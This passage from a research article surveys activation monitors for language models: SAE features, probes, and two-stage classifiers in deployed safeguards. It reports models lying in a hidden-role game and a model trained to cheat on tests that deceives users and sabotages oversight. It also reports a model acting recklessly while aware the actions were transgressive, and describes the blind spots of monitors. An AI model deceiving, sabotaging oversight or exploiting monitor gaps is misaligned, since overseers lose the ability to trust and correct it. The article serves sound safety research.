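If both scores reflect only the text, they rank these prompts in the same order. If that order ranks $A$'s refusals higher 70% of the time, it ranks $B$'s higher 30% of the time, so $\Pi$ is $0.7 + 0.3 - 1 = 0$. If each score instead follows its own model's decisions with 70% accuracy, $\Pi$ is $0.7 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$.

The main monitor in the study was Latent Guard, an earlier proposal that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It is meant to catch harmful requests that the model would answer. When the monitor was read at the end of the request, its median $\Pi$ was 0.04, so its output was largely independent of what each model went on to do. When it was read just before the reply, $\Pi$ was 0.23. The model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal phrase reached a $\Pi$ of 0.45.

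Latent Guard was not very good at detecting harm. On the reworded prompts, its median AUROC was 0.65 even with 2,000 training examples per class, compared with 0.75 for a classifier that counts words. Linear probes did better, but they did not outperform classifiers that used only a numerical summary of the text. The probes had a clear advantage only on harmful requests presented with a respectable justification, where their AUROC was 0.11 higher.

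The reading just before the reply appears to work much better. With its false alarms again matched to the model's own refusals of harmless prompts, it caught a median of 44% of the harmful prompts across the 15 models, while the models refused a median of 32%. The typical gain within one model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. The reading was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

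Several results suggest that this gain comes from reading the refusal decision more finely. Directions built from refused and answered prompts caught about as many harmful prompts, 40% to 45%. At this position, a linear probe got worse with more training on harm labels. Its median gain over refusal fell from 8 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, and it also depended less on the model's decision. Across all 38 readings, only those with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 reliably beat refusal.

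A monitor that copies the model's decision to refuse can catch more than the refusals themselves because its score also registers near-refusals. Part of the gain also comes from undercounting refusals. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of a list of phrases, which missed refusals in other words. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers found only 13 that gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or reworded refusals. The audit didn't single out the replies that the monitor had flagged, but the researchers read the openings of 12 of those and found that three or four complied outright, so some of the gain may be real.

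A harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay set off false alarms in both of Latent Guard's readings, but on different models. Llama-3-8B answered the request, and only the reading at the end of the request raised a false alarm, apparently because of the word "murder". Google's Gemma-3-12B refused, and only the reading just before the reply raised one.

An SAE alarm that takes the maximum over all tokens doesn't show where the feature fired, so the feature could be tracking either the prompt's wording or the model's refusal. The operator can check by recording where it fires and by comparing its activations on harmful prompts that the model refuses with those on similar prompts that it answers. If activations are high only on the refused prompts, the alarm is mostly detecting the model's own decision to refuse.

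### Whether deception features fire when a model deceives

A feature that fires on stories about betrayal may be correctly labelled "deception", but there is no obvious reason to expect it to fire when a model makes a plain false statement about itself, since the text of a lie rarely mentions deception.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined what such features do when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. A prewritten transcript puts the model in the sixth round as the hidden leader of one faction. The other players ask which faction it belongs to, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

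The researchers then searched the published labels of Gemma Scope features for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and checked the matching features on examples of lying. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples from the game. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. Because the game involves hidden roles, that feature may be responding to secrecy as a topic rather than to the model's lying. Showing that it tracks lying would require comparing its activations on honest and dishonest answers in the same game.

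They also found that the features did not activate on selected transcripts from earlier work on a simulated stock trader that hid its use of inside information. But GPT-4 produced those lies, and the features belong to a Gemma model. This part of the experiment therefore tests whether Gemma's features respond when Gemma reads another model's deception, rather than whether they detect Gemma's own conduct.

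This is a small pilot by independent researchers, and the finding is qualitative. They ran too few trials on most models to draw statistical conclusions. The instructions also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies resemble moves in a game more than attempts to mislead a user. An appendix describes two of the supposedly inactive features as "consistently flagged" without making clear whether the keyword search or the activations flagged them. The study is enough to show that a deception feature shouldn't be trusted because of its name, but not to estimate a miss rate.

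DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to control lying by turning more than 100 features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B. Suppressing features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop the model from lying about its faction, although suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also badly damaged the model's coherence. These results are only indirect evidence against an alarm, because a feature that does not cause lying could still reliably indicate it.

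In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the feature labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between cases where it made the illegal trade and cases where it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters. But the features that best separated them had labels such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", which could reflect differences in what the texts discuss. The researchers also chose these features using the same cases they used to show the separation.

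### A feature that tells misaligned models apart

OpenAI researchers had more success by starting from the model's conduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. When the examples gave bad advice in one field, the model began to behave maliciously in others. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

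To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features and 44 test prompts. For each feature $i$, they computed

$$\Delta_i = \text{average of } f_i \text{ after fine-tuning} - \text{average of } f_i \text{ before}$$

where the averages run over all the tokens in the test conversations except the system message, which holds the developer's instructions. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and looked for those that made it misbehave. They also subtracted the directions in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misbehaviour went away. Ten features passed both tests.

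The most influential of these features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to role-play. Its $\Delta_i$ perfectly separated misaligned models from well-behaved ones across the kinds of fine-tuning data they compared, so any threshold between the two groups would have had 100% sensitivity and no false positives among those models. Averages over a single prompt were also enough to tell the models apart.

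A perfect score on these models doesn't establish the error rate on new ones. The researchers ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models, so they evaluated the features partly on the models used to select them, although they note that one misaligned model is enough to rank the most relevant features at the top. To measure the error rate on new models, an operator would have to fix the threshold first and then apply it to models that weren't used to choose the feature.

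$\Delta_i$ also describes a whole model, whereas the alarm for dangerous content judges single texts. $\Delta_i$ compares a feature's average activation over many tokens with the average in a known good version of the model. A small shift can show up clearly in such an average even when activations on individual texts overlap. On single texts, the same feature would probably raise many false alarms, because its strongest examples include a published transcript of wartime airmen joking about their attacks. On a jailbreak prompt, it would respond to what the user wrote, whether or not the model then misbehaved.

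The feature's error rate also depends on what it is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data and found that the feature's average activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad. Models trained on that little bad data gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation, where misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. The rise at 5% is a false alarm if the feature is meant to detect current misconduct, but an early and correct warning if it is meant to detect training data that could corrupt the model in larger amounts.

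A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests gave a similar result. It scored 0% on the main evaluation, but the feature was more active in it than in a version trained without cheating. Other tests showed that the cheating version was more likely to deceive users about tools it didn't have and to sabotage oversight, so the feature's activity was a sign of misconduct that the main evaluation had missed.

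Versions of GPT-4o that were briefly fine-tuned on answers written by people gave a moderate to high share of answers that the grader counted as misaligned, but the toxic-persona feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a separate effect, since these models were also often incoherent and their bad answers were less clearly malicious. An operator who wants to catch every model that gives harmful answers would count them as misses, but the low activation may be correct if the aim is to catch models that have taken on a malicious character.

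The same researchers found a deception feature in the cheating model. It fires strongly on conversations in which one character lies to another, and increasing its activation made GPT-4o more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use. This is evidence against a strict separation between topic and conduct, since at least one feature connected with the subject of deception also influences deceptive conduct. However, increasing a feature's activation doesn't show how often it fires when a model deceives unprompted.

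### Whether the feature, the label or the target is at fault

When a deception feature doesn't fire on a lie, the operator may need to change what the feature is used to detect, its label or the SAE, and each repair needs different evidence. The operator can first run the feature on stories about deceit. If it fires, the feature and its label are sound, but the operator is using it to detect the wrong thing. If it doesn't fire, the label is probably wrong. To test the SAE, the operator can train a probe to tell lies from honest answers in the same setting. If the probe succeeds on new cases where no feature does, that would show that the model's activations contain the information and the SAE has failed to isolate it.

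*The Secret Agenda* doesn't settle which explanation is correct. It suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that lying may involve mechanisms no single feature captures. It is at least as plausible that the features detect talk of deception rather than acts of deception, a problem that would remain even with perfect labels and a perfect SAE. In Schwarz's matched pairs, the choice of target is more clearly at fault, because training on pairs with the right contrast recovered most of the distinction that training on broad data had missed.

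The toxic-persona feature avoided the problem because Wang and colleagues defined the misconduct before they looked for a feature. Someone searching feature labels for "gives dangerous advice about cars" would not have chosen it, because it is a feature for quotations from unpleasant characters. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, features chosen using labelled examples did far better than features chosen by name. The examples for an alarm have to vary the target while keeping the subject the same, with lectures and requests for help to test for intention, and compliant answers and refusals to test for the model's conduct.

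## What developers use to monitor their models

Developers who monitor live traffic start from labelled examples, and the activation monitors they describe in detail are probes trained on those examples. Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen Claude's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind uses probes to screen requests to Gemini for cyberattacks. Their papers on these systems don't describe a live alarm that thresholds an interpretable feature, and neither does OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Developers publish only some details of their safeguards, so such an alarm may still exist.

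### Cheap monitors

Anthropic turned to probes to save money. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude with separate language models trained to recognise dangerous exchanges. These models added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid most of that cost by reusing activations that the guarded model already computes.

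The monitors' training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about building biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written while attacking other classifiers. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded harmful.

Because ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low false-alarm rates, the researchers plotted sensitivity against the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and measured the area under that curve. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. They compared the monitors with standalone classifiers of several sizes:

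| Monitor | Extra compute | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | about 0.1% | Below a standalone classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | about 0.1% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on a question added to the prompt | 3% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier | about 4.25% | Slightly above a standalone classifier costing 25% |

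Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the compute figures for the retrained layer and for the two probes that use the least compute are only illustrative. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The study did not test SAE features.

All of these monitors read only the prompt, and nobody had tried to attack them directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore call for testing them against direct attacks before anyone deploys them.

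### Screening in two stages

A cheap monitor can also decide which cases a better classifier should see. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per case, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of cases, then

$$\text{average cost} = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model and passes 5% of cases to a second stage that uses as much compute as the model itself, the two stages together use 5.1% as much compute as the model. In the cheap-monitors study, using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold without significantly weakening detection.

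The two kinds of error have very different effects here. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are dangerous, and the second stage blocks 95% of the dangerous prompts it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows three hypothetical first stages.

| First stage | Dangerous prompts passed on | Harmless prompts passed on | Dangerous prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
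| 99% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 99 | about 50,000 | 94 | about 500 |
| 99% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | 99 | about 100,000 | 94 | about 1,000 |
| 80% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 80 | about 50,000 | 76 | about 500 |

Doubling the first stage's false alarms doubles the second stage's workload and raises the share of harmless prompts blocked from 0.05% to 0.1%, but the system still catches the same 94 dangerous prompts. If the first stage's sensitivity drops to 80%, the system catches 18 fewer, and a better second stage can't recover the 20 dangerous prompts that never reach it. In general, the system's sensitivity is $s_1 s_2$, where $s_2$ is the second stage's sensitivity on the dangerous prompts that reach it, so it can't exceed $s_1$.

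On the study's fixed test set, using two stages sometimes worked slightly better than using the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. An attacker could undo this gain by finding prompts that reliably get past the weaker monitor.

### Probes in production

Anthropic's later system follows this design. In an intermediate version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a small language model as the first stage and set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first stage used about a third as much compute per case as the second but ran on everything, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the total ($0.33$ out of $0.33 + 0.10$). Replacing the small model with a probe removed most of the first stage's compute.

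The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a text classifier and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on live traffic that began in December 2025, the system escalated 5.5% of exchanges and refused 0.05%. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges therefore ended in a refusal, so the probe would block far too many exchanges if it were used by itself.

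| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and language model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

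The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. The lead in robustness is less certain, because it comes from one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. A system with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000 could produce a result that good by chance. These rates count attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions. They don't measure sensitivity, which can't be calculated for the live traffic because nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges it contained.

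In tests on stored attacks, the probe worked best when it read all layers. About 1.4% of attacks then succeeded, at a threshold where 0.1% of ordinary conversations were refused. Using fewer layers gave worse results, and an SAE feature usually reads only one. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. This supports the hope that internal monitors, or at least probes, fail on different cases from other safeguards.

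Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests. The probe takes the maximum over weighted averages of ten tokens.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% | 14.1% |
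| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that become malicious gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe matches a classifier that needs far more computation on short attacks and does better on long ones, but it misses about twice as many attacks that develop over several turns. Sending the 8% of cases that fell between the probe's two thresholds to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, and according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, both companies have deployed probe-first systems. Determined attackers can still evade activation monitors, and Kramár and colleagues report that the techniques they tested do little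 to reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

Anthropic has since extended internal monitoring to computer crime. It introduced probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6 to flag cyber misuse in real time, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that respond to topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When Fable's cybersecurity classifiers are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A false alarm then does less harm because the user still gets help, so the threshold can be lower.

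With its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to detect cyber abuse, which it says can stop unsafe answers during generation. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system pauses an answer when the activations suggest harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. OpenAI doesn't specify in *Path to Astra* whether these classifiers are probes, combinations of SAE features or something else. Tillman and Mossing's earlier research at OpenAI doesn't settle the question, because they tested both probes and features.

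OpenAI also reports that the cyber safeguards on one GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This figure covers all the safeguards combined and does not measure their sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

The activation classifiers look for misuse by users. OpenAI uses other classifiers to catch misconduct by Astra, checking the model's written reasoning and its actions. In Axios' report *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and named activation monitoring as one idea it might integrate in response.

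### A possible place for a feature

A monitor's first stage can screen for topic and leave intent to a later stage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier safeguards began with a fast classifier that determined only whether content was related to biology, followed by one that needed more compute. A feature that tracks a dangerous topic could serve as the first stage. It would send both lectures and requests for weapons to the second stage, which would tell them apart.

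Low sensitivity is the obstacle to using SAE features as the first stage of a monitor. Tian and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of about 0.85 for SAEs with 1 million features. At that sensitivity, the first stage would miss 15 of every 100 dangerous prompts even with the threshold at zero, and those prompts would never reach the second stage.

A feature could instead run alongside a probe, and either one could escalate a case. Suppose the probe misses 5 of 100 dangerous prompts and the feature independently catches 60% of those, so the pair misses only 2. If the feature fires on 1% of harmless prompts, it adds at most one percentage point to the share of traffic escalated. That tradeoff would be worthwhile, but both monitors read the same model and may miss the same prompts. Tillman and Mossing gained almost nothing by adding SAE features to their best probe. An operator would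 have to measure how many of the probe's misses the feature catches before accepting the extra escalations.

### Running costs

Multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers entry by entry and adding up the results takes about $2d$ operations. A monitor that computes $F$ features therefore needs about $2dF$ operations per token. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a size that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use in an example, the costs are:

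| Monitor | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| One ReLU feature, or a linear probe on one layer | about 8,000 |
| Linear probe on 46 layers | about 377,000 |
| 1,000 ReLU features | about 8 million |
| Separate language model with 4 billion parameters | about 8 billion |
| Full SAE encoder with 1 million features | about 8 billion |
| Full SAE encoder with 34 million features | about 280 billion |

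Computing one SAE feature takes almost no extra compute once the model has computed its activations. Running a full SAE with 1 million features takes as much compute as a small language model used as a classifier, and one with 34 million features takes about five times as much as a language model with 27 billion parameters. The larger SAE's encoder would also have about 139 billion weights to keep in memory. A TopK SAE requires the full computation even for one feature, unless a fixed cutoff replaces the TopK rule.

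Using a probe for the initial screening and running the SAE only on the cases it escalates would reduce computation. If 5.5% of tokens reached the SAE, an encoder with 1 million features would use about 450 million operations per token, averaged over all traffic. A reviewer could then see which features fired on each flagged exchange.

### What changes when the model is retrained

A classifier that reads text can guard a new model without modification, although its error rates may change if the new model writes differently. A probe or a feature reads activations, and retraining can change the activations that a given text produces. An operator who keeps an old feature therefore has to run it on the new model and check several things:

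- whether the SAE still reconstructs the activations well, including outside any dominant direction;
- whether texts from the whole activation range still fit the feature's label;
- how many texts from a separate dangerous collection the feature misses, in each language and at each length that users send;
- how many harmless texts from current traffic pass the threshold.

If developers also retrain the SAE, they have to find the feature again, and they may fail because many features don't recur from one training run to the next.

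The surrounding software also needs testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues discovered during development that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend end-to-end tests of the system and regular attacks by human testers. If a bug made a feature-based monitor read the wrong layer, the alarm could stop firing, and developers could mistake this for a drop in dangerous content.

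### Features in pre-release audits

Features have a more established role before release, when researchers examine a model's behaviour and can investigate any feature that activates. Anthropic used SAE features this way in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE on a snapshot, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

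Anthropic's researchers also used gradients to find the features that influenced what the model did. A common version of this calculation multiplies a feature's activation by the slope of some output with respect to that activation:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $y$ might be the model's preference for taking a forbidden action over stopping. A feature with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 has an attribution of 2, which estimates how much the preference would fall without that feature. A feature with an activation of 20 and a slope of zero has an attribution of zero. Attribution lets an auditor concentrate on features that mattered to the action, whereas a simple activation threshold would be more likely to flag the second feature. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the feature is turned down, so auditors still need to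 confirm it by experiment.

Auditors can also alter the internal representations they find. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that when it suppressed the model's representations of being evaluated, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. The behavioural tests may therefore have understated how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

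By June 2026, the assessment of Claude Mythos 5 included automated monitoring of activations for signs that the model knew it was misbehaving or being tested without writing it in its output. Anthropic concluded that the model was aware some of its reckless actions were transgressive as it carried them out. The assessment also drew on behavioural tests, a review of the training data and outside testers.

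A miss matters less in such an audit than in a live alarm because one good example can reveal a pattern. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of the transcripts and a feature has a 20% chance of catching each case. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one case is above 99.99%, while a live alarm with the same sensitivity would stop only about 10 of the 50. With just three cases to find, the audit's chance of catching at least one falls to 49%. A feature that systematically misses one kind of misconduct could fail to reveal it no matter how many transcripts the auditors collect.

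Human reviewers are also important. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises research in which audits caught overt saboteurs, but people had to read the transcripts because automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes natural language autoencoders, an alternative to features that Anthropic also used on Claude Opus 4.6. One module turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Like an SAE, the system learns by reconstruction, but it produces a sentence instead of a list of feature activations, so an auditor doesn't have to choose features in advance. Training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so the auditor has to check the description against other evidence.

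An inactive feature is harder to use as evidence than an active one. The deception features in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game were inactive during most of the lies, so an auditor who took inactivity as a sign of honesty would have missed those lies.
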